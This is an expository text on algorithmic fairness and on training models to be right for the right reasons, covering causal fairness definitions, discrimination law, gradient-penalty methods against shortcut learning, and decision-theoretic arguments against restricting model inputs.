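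An accurate prediction can still be unfair when the predicted outcome is a product of injustice. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine a mortgage lender whose model predicts default accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she had no reliable childcare. Another is just as likely to default but has not suffered comparable disadvantages. The model treats them as alike, and its forecasts will stay accurate as long as social conditions stay the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the two cases are not alike in the sense that justice requires. They want human decision makers to examine how injustice produced the data, since removing a feature would not make the applicants any less likely to default.

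### Why fairness researchers turned to causal graphs

Computer scientists have tried to express some of these judgments as rules for models. Simple comparisons between groups are a poor basis for such rules because they can make a fair model look unfair or an unfair model look fair.

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34.6 percent of the women. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) note in *Capuchin* that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and that within departments there was a slight bias in favour of women. Anyone who holds applicants responsible for their choice of department will conclude that the overall gap isn't evidence of discrimination.

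*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates the opposite error with an invented case. A system fires 5.8 percent of teachers who start the year with weak classes and 5.8 percent of those who start with strong ones. It looks fair only because weak classes are concentrated in poor districts, where the system rarely fires anyone. In rich districts, it fires 25 percent of teachers with weak classes and 6.75 percent of those with strong ones. Across all districts, it would fire 13 percent of teachers if they all had weak classes and about 4.4 percent if they all had strong ones.

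### One applicant under four rules

An invented hiring example shows how the main causal rules differ. A firm scores applicants on a test result, years of experience, hobbies and first name.

`gender → name → experience → score`

`gender → experience`

`gender → hobby → score`

`name → score`

`test result → score`

Gender has no effect on the test result. But a female-sounding name has cost applicants a year of experience, because earlier employers called them back less often, and being a woman has cost a further two years for other reasons:

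$$X = 8 - 2G - N + U$$

X is years of experience, G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, N is 1 for a female-sounding name and 0 otherwise, and U is everything else that affects a career. Ada has 6 years of experience and a female-sounding name, so her N is 1. Ben has 8 years of experience, and his N is 0.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, requires that a person would have received the same score if their protected attribute had been different. Writing Ŷ for the score and W for the recorded features other than gender, the rule is

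$$\Pr(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}(U)=y\mid W=w,G=g)=\Pr(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}(U)=y\mid W=w,G=g)$$

The subscript G←g′ stands for an intervention that sets gender to g′. Ada's record gives 6 = 8 − 2 − 1 + U, so U is 1. With U kept at 1 and G set to 0, which in this example also gives her a male-sounding name, the equation gives 9 years of experience. Ada must therefore score as well with her 6 years as her male counterpart would with 9. A score based on X + 2G + N meets this requirement and puts her ahead of Ben.

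The simplest way to comply is to use only features that the protected attribute does not influence, which here leaves the test result. Merely removing the attribute is not enough. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so a price based on colour overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race to the regression removes the overcharge. The rule can even disqualify the outcome as a target. If prejudiced employers leave some people jobless and therefore more likely to default, a lender may not simply predict default. (Whether race can be treated as a cause at all is disputed.)

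*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers two alternatives that require a person to label some of the variables. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Some people see choice of department at Berkeley this way. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. If the firm labels experience as resolving, Ada's 6 years can count as 6, and Ben scores higher. The firm can't use hobbies, because the path from gender through hobby to score contains no resolving variable.

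The other alternative starts from the presumption that influences are acceptable and objects only to those that pass through a *proxy*, here the applicant's name. A score shows no proxy discrimination if setting the name from outside would not change the distribution of scores:

$$\Pr(\hat Y\mid do(N=n))=\Pr(\hat Y\mid do(N=n'))$$

Leave out the test and hobbies for simplicity and let the score be Ŷ = aN + bX. Setting N from outside gives

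$$\hat Y=(a-b)N+b(8-2G+U)$$

so N disappears only if a equals b. The score must then depend on X + N, which credits Ada with 7 years. Leaving the name out would not satisfy the rule, because her name has already cost her a year of experience. The rule allows the firm to consider hobbies, which the resolving-variable rule forbids. Read literally, it would also let the firm deduct points for being a woman, unless the firm labels gender itself as one of the proxies.

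*Interventional fairness* asks for a list of admissible features, through which the protected attribute may affect the decision. Salimi and colleagues call their version "justifiable fairness". Following Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, and writing K for the admissible features, the rule is

$$\Pr(\hat Y=y\mid do(G=g),do(K=k))=\Pr(\hat Y=y\mid do(G=g'),do(K=k))$$

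for every value of K, G and Ŷ. If experience is admissible, someone can imagine fixing every applicant's experience at 6 years and then switching their gender. The distribution of scores must not change. Hobbies are again barred, since switching gender would change them.

The interventional rule compares populations, so it can miss unfairness to individuals. Suppose half the men and half the women pass the test, whatever their experience, and the firm hires the men who pass and the women who fail. It hires half of each group, so the equation holds, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different. Counterfactual fairness forbids this policy, while the interventional rule forbids it only if the equation must also hold with the test result fixed.

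| Rule | Ada's 6 years may count as | Hobbies | First name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 9 | Only the part gender does not affect | Only the part gender does not affect |
| No unresolved discrimination (experience is resolving) | 6 | Barred | Barred |
| No proxy discrimination (name is a proxy) | 7 | Allowed | Only to undo its effect on experience |
| Interventional fairness (experience is admissible) | 6 | Barred | Barred |

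All four rules allow the test result. Counterfactual fairness also allows a few things that look odd, such as a preference for short names if gender doesn't affect name length. The proxy rule would forbid that preference if the firm labelled the whole name a proxy.

The interventional rule needs the least causal knowledge. Galhotra and colleagues show that a model satisfies it if the output adds no information about the protected attribute once the admissible features are known, and an analyst can check this without a complete causal graph. Salimi and colleagues alter the training data to achieve something similar. On a standard dataset of adults' incomes, one of their algorithms removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1 percent. But someone still has to decide what is admissible. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when people agree on which variables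 are resolving, the statistics of predictions, features and outcomes can't in general show whether a model discriminates, because different causal graphs can produce the same statistics. Critics also cite a theorem that causal fairness rules almost always produce policies that are worse by the decision maker's own goals than some available alternative.

### What people consider fair to use

Surveys suggest that the public cares about causation but also about several other things. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about features for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Respondents judged whether each feature was fair to use and rated it on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy, whether people choose it and whether it causes the outcome. A person's ratings predicted their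 verdict on fairness with more than 85 percent accuracy. The verdicts therefore match people's other opinions about a feature, but the survey doesn't show which opinion came first, since a person who dislikes a feature may rate it badly on everything.

*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) describes a nationally representative survey of Americans about how fair it is for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of data, from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents were told that the data predicted claims or defaults, but that alone did not satisfy them, and they drew sharp distinctions between kinds of data. In their own words, they asked whether the data had a logical connection with the outcome and whether a category lumped together people who were morally different.

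Some US states have written the second concern into law. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites Kiviat's research, which found that many of them limit how much weight car insurers may give to the effects of "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, child or parent. A bereaved person who falls behind on bills may be more likely to make a claim. The laws protect that person anyway, because the hardship was not their fault.

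### Where the law already requires a connection

Discrimination law often requires a criterion to be sufficiently related to the decision. In the United States, an employer whose hiring criterion disproportionately excludes one race or sex must show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. British law requires such a criterion to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither standard strictly requires causation. For example, an American employer can sometimes defend a hiring test by showing that scores correlate with job performance.

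The American rule, known as disparate impact, has lost much of its government support. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the rule from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. For employment, however, the rule is part of a statute, which an executive order can't repeal, so workers can still sue.

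Other parts of the law restrict the inference itself. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, divides the American requirement to treat people as individuals into two parts. The first rejects inferences about a person from their membership of a protected group, and the second forbids treating people differently for the sake of equality between groups. The second part creates a problem for counterfactual fairness. If the firm credited Ada with three extra years because she is a woman, it would satisfy the formula, but Ben could argue that it had treated him worse because of his sex.

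Proxies are harder for the law to handle. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. They count a feature as an objectionable proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic is causally linked to that outcome, perhaps through something nobody recorded. Suppose a first name predicts how long an employee will stay only because gender affects how long people stay. The name is then a proxy even if the employer never thought about gender. Whether it is lawful to use a correlation can therefore depend on what produced it.

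The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general rule about grounds. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) has prohibited AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that help a human assess a person's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This condition is close to Thomson's requirement, although the Act does not say that the link must be causal.

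American insurance regulators have settled for something weaker than causation. In 2019 New York's financial regulator told life insurers that they needed a valid explanation, as well as statistical evidence, for treating applicants differently on the basis of outside data. In 2020 the national association of state insurance commissioners adopted guidance that advises regulators to ask for a "rational explanation" of each variable in a pricing model. This means a plausible account of how the variable relates to the risk of loss, in terms an ordinary person can follow. The guidance explicitly does not require strict proof of causation.

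### Is an arbitrary ground wrong in itself?

Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), argue that an arbitrary decision does not in general wrong the person it affects. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* reports their distinction between applying rules inconsistently and consistently applying rules that have no good reasons behind them. Governments usually owe people reasons, but private companies are often free to decide badly, and an applicant whom one firm turns down for a silly reason can apply to another.

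Creel and Hellman object when one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities. Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants on grounds unrelated to the job. If their grounds are independent, all ten will reject about one applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model, they will all reject the same half. The harm comes from the uniformity. Requiring each ground to be causally connected with the job is one way to prevent it, but the employers could also use different models.

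The textbook chapter replies that people expect good reasons for important decisions even from private firms, and that an employer who hires by sneaker colour disrespects applicants. This is plausible, but it supports a narrower restriction than the slogan about legitimate grounds suggests. The case is strong for courts, welfare offices and models that a whole industry shares. It is weak for a small firm with many competitors, and weaker still for a bank's system for detecting stolen credit cards, where a mistake does the customer little harm.

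Selbst and Barocas (2018) make a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They warn that people tend to accept a model's rule once they can think of a story that makes sense of it, even though such a story doesn't justify the rule. An insurer can easily say that people who are careless with bills are careless on the road, but this could be false, or it could be true and still be an unfair reason to charge a widow more. A relation that nobody can explain may also be real and harmless. Requiring an intuitive connection would therefore rule out useful discoveries and still allow familiar prejudices.

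This is a serious problem for the insurance rules, which require a plausible explanation, because an insurer can satisfy them with a fluent one. It is less of a problem for Jorgensen's conditions, because whether a person controls a feature does not depend on how good the story about it sounds. Selbst and Barocas would have regulators ask how the developers built the model and why they chose its target, data and constraints, which would at least reveal the choices that a story about a single feature leaves out. A rejected applicant would still need some way to argue that a particular feature should not have counted, and an insurer's stated explanation helps with that even when it is wrong, because it gives the applicant a claim to dispute.

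## The case from expert knowledge: models should be right for the right reasons

Training data often fit several rules equally well, and nothing in the data favours the one the designer intended. Invariant risk minimization is meant to solve this by comparing data from different environments, but many designers have data from only one source, or from several sources with the same shortcut. In medicine and the sciences, though, specialists usually know that certain parts of the input are irrelevant to the answer. In 2017 Ross and colleagues proposed a way to build this knowledge into training, and many later methods build on theirs.

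Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable about learning from examples alone. A father stands on a motorway bridge with his young son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says he understands, but then calls an old red Volkswagen Beetle a sports car because he thinks all sports cars are red. Enough examples would have corrected him, but his father could also have just told him that colour doesn't matter.

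Ross and colleagues created the same ambiguity with five-by-five-pixel images. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Neither was true in the other class, so a network could classify perfectly by checking only the corners or only the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it. If the designers had wanted the top-row rule, more images of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

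One definition of "right for the right reasons" requires a model's rules to generalize well and to agree with what experts know. A rule based on chest tubes can generalize well without agreeing with expert knowledge. A rule can also agree with expert knowledge but generalize poorly. Doctors accept a typical symptom as evidence of pneumonia, but a model that learned how much weight to give that symptom in one hospital can overestimate or underestimate the risk in another.

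Experimental evidence also suggests that the two conditions differ. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) studied models that answer questions about pictures and measured, for example, whether a model kept its answer when irrelevant parts of a picture changed. Such measures predicted accuracy under changed conditions no better than ordinary accuracy did. A designer who wants both robustness and the approval of experts therefore has to test for each.

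### Adding reasons to the loss

Training with this method requires a great many explanations of predictions, so each one must be quick to compute. Ross and colleagues use the *input gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes when each input feature changes slightly. It is one kind of *attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, a popular alternative, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On images of digits, LIME took about 1.5 seconds per explanation, while the gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

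Annotators then mark irrelevant features. A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

$$C+\lambda_1 R+\lambda_2 W$$

where

$$C=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk},\qquad R=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2,\qquad W=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term, C, is the *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification. Here y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 if not, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class, so the term is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The second term contains R, the sum of the squared gradients at all marked features, so it penalizes any influence of those features, upward or downward. The third term, *weight decay*, penalizes large parameters θ, which tends to keep the model's response smooth.

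A simple model with two classes shows what the second term does. Let the probability p of the first class depend on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, and suppose an expert marks x₂ as irrelevant. For one example, the squared gradient is

$$\big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2$$

or 0.64w₂² if the model is 90 percent sure. Setting w₂ to zero removes the penalty, and the model then ignores x₂ on every input. (The penalty also vanishes if the model is undecided, with p at one half, but the first term discourages that.)

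Ross and colleagues decided against instead rewarding large gradients on the relevant features, because those gradients should often be small. If an image is unmistakably a 7, changing one pixel of the 7 should hardly affect the answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. Experts can also say what is irrelevant more easily than they can list everything that matters.

The penalty is soft because annotations may be imprecise. Someone who marks the corner of an X-ray to exclude a scanner token may also cover the edge of a lung. Deleting the marked region would remove that part of the lung, but a penalized model can still use it if doing so improves the predictions enough. The marks also differ from image to image, so a feature can be irrelevant in one and important in another.

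The designer still has to choose λ₁, the weight of the penalty. Picking the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, doesn't work here, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

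The marks can't show whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction. Ross and colleagues open with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Doctors consider asthma relevant to pneumonia, and they objected that it should raise the estimated risk. Marking asthma would discourage the model from using it at all, which is safer than the original rule but still wrong. Ross and colleagues leave specifying a direction to future work.

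### Tests with planted shortcuts

Their network had a test accuracy of 96 percent on ordinary MNIST digits. They then made Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With ordinary training, the network was 99.6 percent accurate on the training images and 55 percent accurate on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

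A second test, Iris-Cancer, joined records of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers so that the flower species always matched the tumour class. An ordinary network classified 92 percent of test cases correctly, but only 81 percent once the researchers removed the four flower measurements. A network trained with a penalty for relying on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

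These results are good evidence that the penalty changed what the networks did, because the researchers measured accuracy after altering or removing the shortcut instead of relying only on the explanations. But they had planted the shortcuts themselves and could mark them without error, whereas a hospital would first have to find its shortcuts.

Annotating images needn't take long. In the five-by-five colour task, about 1,000 annotated images, or 5 percent of the data, were enough to move the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of them.

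Expert knowledge can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When the marks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 images, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy when images were scarce, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn. An expert who forbids an easier rule may therefore have to supply more examples for the network to learn the harder one.

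### Letting an expert choose between models

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what to mark. For these cases Ross and colleagues designed a search that produces several models with different rules:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. In each training example, mark the features with the largest gradients (often those at least 67 percent as large as the largest).
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features, so that it has to find another rule.
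4. Repeat, adding to the marks each time, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then looks at the explanations and picks the model with the best reasons. The expert only has to recognize a bad rule, which is easier than anticipating one. In the colour task, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, as expected with only two good rules. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although no one had flagged the squares. Later models sometimes used the squares again, so the expert's choice matters.

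The search can fail when a model uses several sufficient features at once. Ross gives the example of two classes of points on a plane, one with both coordinates positive and the other with both negative. Either coordinate is enough to tell them apart, but the first model draws a diagonal boundary that uses both. The search then marks both coordinates everywhere and leaves the next model nothing to work with. Ross's solution is to train the models together and penalize similarity between their gradients v and w, measured by

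$$\frac{(v^{\top}w)^2}{(v^{\top}v)(w^{\top}w)}$$

The score is 1 if the two models' gradients are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Two models with diagonal boundaries score 1, a diagonal and a vertical boundary score one half, and a vertical and a horizontal boundary score 0. Training two models jointly produced one with a vertical boundary and one with a horizontal boundary.

### Corrections in dialogue

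Later researchers brought experts into the training process. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. It was almost perfect, which made the team suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible symptoms. Explanations of the network's predictions showed that it was using the agar gel around the leaf samples. Any plant scientist would know that the gel is not part of the disease, even if they can't be certain what a very early infection should look like.

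In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model repeatedly picks an example and shows the user its prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation points to something irrelevant, the user marks that part. The program can then apply a gradient penalty, or it can make copies of the example with the marked part randomized and the label unchanged. The model learns from the copies that the marked part does not affect the answer, and this method also works for models without gradients.

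Experts have little time, so it matters which explanations they see. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing these explanations. One is to show those that concentrate most on a few parts of the input, because networks tend to learn simple shortcuts quickly and rely on them heavily. They also point out that users can help without knowing the true cause of the outcome, as long as they can recognize an obvious shortcut.

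### Marking concepts instead of pixels

Marking part of an image can't show a model which property of that part to use or ignore. If every 9 in the training data is the same colour, a network may call a 0 of that colour a 9, and its explanation will correctly highlight the digit. Marking the digit's pixels as irrelevant would discourage the network from using its shape as well as its colour. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, therefore split the model in two. One part turns the image into a list of objects with their size, shape, material and colour, and the other makes its decision from that list. With one instruction, a user can then tell the model to ignore colour in a single image, a whole class or all the data.

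*Concept bottleneck models* have a similar structure, since they make their predictions from concepts that people can inspect. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert removes unwanted concepts, and the model is then retrained. Other methods work on a model's internal activations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one from 2025, in which Casademunt and colleagues removed labelled concepts from the activations while fine-tuning the model.

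Marking regions remains common in medicine, where radiologists already draw boxes around abnormalities. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) uses a separate set of boxes for each disease, so that a model gets no credit for diagnosing one disease from the site of another. The method penalizes a model for using evidence outside the box but doesn't require it to use everything inside, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

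The expert may be another AI system. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to propose relevant concepts for each kind of object, such as a long beak for a bird, and a vision model to find them in the images. This saves a great deal of labour, but it weakens the argument from expertise. Elisha and colleagues accept water as supporting evidence for a duck, yet water behind a duck resembles pasture behind a cow, the standard example of a shortcut.

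### Changing the inputs as well as the gradients

A network can satisfy the gradient penalty and still rely on an irrelevant feature, which the two-feature model above does not show. The grey squares in Decoy MNIST had only ten shades in training, so a network's output could be flat around each shade and change only between shades. Its gradient with respect to the square would be zero at every training image, and so would the penalty, but the network would still be using the square to predict the digit. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the penalty works away from the training examples only if the model is smooth enough. It therefore depends on strong weight decay or something similar, which can also make the model worse at using the relevant features.

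A model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to all its inputs. Halving all its gradients cuts the penalty to a quarter, even though the irrelevant features keep the same share of the influence. Younesian and colleagues prevent this by penalizing that share, measured as the squared gradients on irrelevant parts divided by the total. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses the staircase problem by penalizing the largest gradient found near each training example.

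Heo and colleagues prefer to alter the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway. This has a weakness of its own when the shortcut appears in many features at once. Suppose the relevant feature equals the outcome plus noise with a variance of 0.1, and D irrelevant features each copy the outcome exactly. If training adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every copy, a linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of

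$$\frac{10}{10+D}$$

and divides the rest among the copies. With one copy, the relevant feature has 91 percent of the weight. With 90 copies it has 10 percent, because the added noise averages out and the shortcut is readable again. An image can easily contain thousands of irrelevant pixels, so Heo and colleagues combine altered inputs with the gradient penalty.

Ying and colleagues also train on masked inputs. The model must still give the right answer when they blank out everything except the important parts of a picture, and it must be unsure when they blank out the important parts.

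### The premise behind the penalty

Penalizing an explanation is useful only if it changes the behaviour that the explanation describes. Ross and colleagues state this premise on the condition that the explanation is faithful to the model. Input gradients meet this condition in a narrow sense, because they are the model's actual response to tiny changes at a given input. But the staircase shows how little they may reveal about larger changes. Ross concluded from the planted shortcuts that the penalty "actually changes why" a model makes its predictions. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with human explanations was associated with higher accuracy only where the model's explanations were also faithful.

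Training on masked or altered inputs does not need the premise, because it acts directly on the model's answers. The difference matters in practice, since Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that penalties on attributions made explanations look better more reliably than they changed models' behaviour.

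## The case against restriction: use all predictive information and judge the outcomes

Opponents of restriction can argue that the pneumonia model predicted the wrong target, the risk of death under existing care, and still keep asthma as a feature. A hospital needs to know who has asthma to estimate how much admission would help each patient.

On this view, designers should choose the target carefully, let the model use any information that predicts it, and judge the system by its effects on people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues, compares designing a fair algorithm to designing a fair policy. Both require working through the consequences in a particular setting, which can't be done in advance with a formal rule.

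### The value of information

Suppose a decision-maker knows the features x and must choose an action a, with a payoff u that depends on the action and the outcome Y. If a further feature Z becomes available, then

$$E\Big[\max_a E[u(a,Y)\mid x,Z]\,\Big|\,x\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a E[u(a,Y)\mid x]$$

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who sees Z before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of someone who does not. Anyone who sees Z can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so seeing it can't lower their expected payoff. It raises the payoff if some values of Z would make a different action better. This argument works whether Z causes the outcome, results from it or merely shares a cause with it.

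The inequality describes an ideal decision-maker who knows the correct probabilities for the cases at hand, gets the information free and has a payoff that includes everything that matters. A trained model only estimates the probabilities, and it is an empirical question whether a model that uses every feature stays accurate in new conditions. The inequality also assumes that people don't change their behaviour once they learn that Z affects decisions.

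In a simple lending example, the lender receives the gain from using more predictive information. Two groups of equal size apply for loans. One defaults at a rate of 5 percent and the other at 15 percent, and the lender breaks even at 12 percent. Profit per loan, in percentage points, is 12 minus the default rate. A lender that can tell the groups apart lends only to the first, earning 7 points on half the applicants, or 3.5 points per applicant. A lender that can't tell them apart estimates a 10 percent risk for everyone, so it lends to all of them and earns 2 points per applicant.

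The feature is therefore worth 1.5 points per applicant to the lender, but the better-informed lender refuses everyone in the second group, 85 percent of whom would have repaid. Among 100 applicants, it avoids between seven and eight defaults and turns away about 42 people who would have repaid.

But hiding the feature does not always help the second group. If loans broke even at a default rate of 8 percent, a lender that couldn't tell the groups apart would refuse everyone, while one that could would still lend to the first group. More information can also help some of the people a crude feature excludes. With the break-even rate back at 12 percent, suppose rent records divide the second group into halves that default at 10 and 20 percent. The lender now accepts the better half as well and earns 4 points per applicant. It still refuses a quarter of all applicants, though 80 percent of them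 would have repaid.

### A theorem about causal fairness rules

Many organizations want more than profit. A college, for instance, may want a diverse class as well as students who will graduate. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that causal fairness rules usually serve such mixed goals badly too.

Their college can admit a fixed share of its applicants, and the value of admitting a person with features x is

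$$u(x)=\Pr(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{belongs to the target group}]$$

The target group might be one that has been underrepresented in higher education. The non-negative number λ measures how much a particular decision-maker values diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy within the same budget is better for every value of λ.

Suppose a college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the majority group, half the applicants would graduate with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. In the target group, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. A lottery would admit about 50 people from each group, and about 65 of them would graduate. If the college instead admitted the 49 strongest majority applicants and the 51 strongest target applicants, it could expect 84.5 graduates and a slightly more diverse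 class. Everyone who values graduates, whether or not they also value diversity, would prefer the second policy, so it strongly dominates the lottery.

Under every undominated policy, the college admits from the top of each group's ranking down to a cut-off, which can differ between groups. Causal fairness rules rarely allow such a policy. One of them, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires that applicants who would graduate if admitted have the same chance of admission in both groups, and that the same hold for applicants who would not graduate. But the college has only two cut-offs to adjust, and the number of places and the first requirement determine both, so the second requirement can be met only by coincidence. By "almost always", Nilforoshan and colleagues mean that the populations in which this coincidence occurs are as rare as dart throws that land exactly on a given line.

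The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, the rule that credited Ada with nine years of experience, and *path-specific fairness*, which lets a protected attribute influence the decision along some causal paths but not others. It does not cover one weaker rule, which requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Even this rule produces dominated policies in some common cases, including the college example.

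To illustrate, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each fairness rule, the researchers computed the best policy it allowed when λ was one quarter. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

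In the simulation, counterfactual fairness allowed only a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. The rule requires each applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. A change of race could lead to any test score, so this average includes everyone in the other group. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can equal theirs only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could select by age but by nothing else.

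The lottery result depends on race having unpredictable effects. If a change of race moved every score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the rule with two cut-offs that differed by that amount. Ada's case worked this way, because the equation subtracted the same number of years from every woman with a female-sounding name. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are exceptional, which is plausible for something as complicated as a test score.

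### What the theorem assumes about values

All the decision-makers in the theorem agree about which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group. In the college example, they differ only in how much they value diversity. This leaves out many real disagreements. In Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's example, a disadvantaged single mother is exactly as likely to default as another applicant. If the two applicants are in the same group, the theorem's set of decision-makers can't include both someone who thinks justice gives her the stronger claim and someone who ranks applicants only by risk.

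The payoff also depends only on who gets admitted, not on the reasons for admitting them. A person who thinks it wrong to hold an applicant's race against them objects to the reason for the decision, even if the policy produces more graduates. The theorem shows what this person would give up by following the principle, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the principle is mistaken. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction between treating fairness rules as ends in themselves and treating them as means to good outcomes. They consider both attitudes defensible in principle but want people who treat the rules as ends to acknowledge the tradeoffs.

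There is also a practical difficulty, because a payoff formula requires an organization to write down how it weighs its values before it chooses a policy. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that organizations can do this. He relies on a 1959 essay by Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials discover how they weigh values such as freedom and security only by comparing particular policies. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating donated organs have come to favour maximizing total benefit over other moral considerations, apparently with little public awareness or debate.

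The theorem is therefore a strong argument against adopting a causal fairness rule to get a more diverse or better-qualified class. It is a much weaker argument against Thomson or Jorgensen, who object to certain kinds of evidence whether or not excluding it would improve results.

### Gillis's simulated lender

Most restrictions in use are simpler than these rules and just remove inputs. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) examines how this affects lending, using mortgage applications from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset. Gillis simulated defaults by fitting a model to lenders' past rejections and scaling the results to match published default statistics. Gillis then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict default using 2,000 applicants with more than 40 variables each, and applied it to another 2,000.

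Because the simulated defaults come from past rejections, they may reproduce any prejudice in those decisions. The simulation is better evidence of how removing inputs works than of how large the effects would be in a real market.

After Gillis removed race, the model still predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white applicants. Gillis then removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the groups' median predicted risks narrowed but did not close, and it narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between people in general. When Gillis kept only a few traditional variables, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and loan characteristics, the predictions bunched together and became less accurate.

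The other variables can also reveal what the lender has removed. From the rest of the data, Gillis could predict whether an applicant was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.9. (Gillis also writes that ordinary loan data reveal race better than postcodes do, but the accuracy figures in the article, 0.79 for loan data and 0.86 for postcodes, point the other way.)

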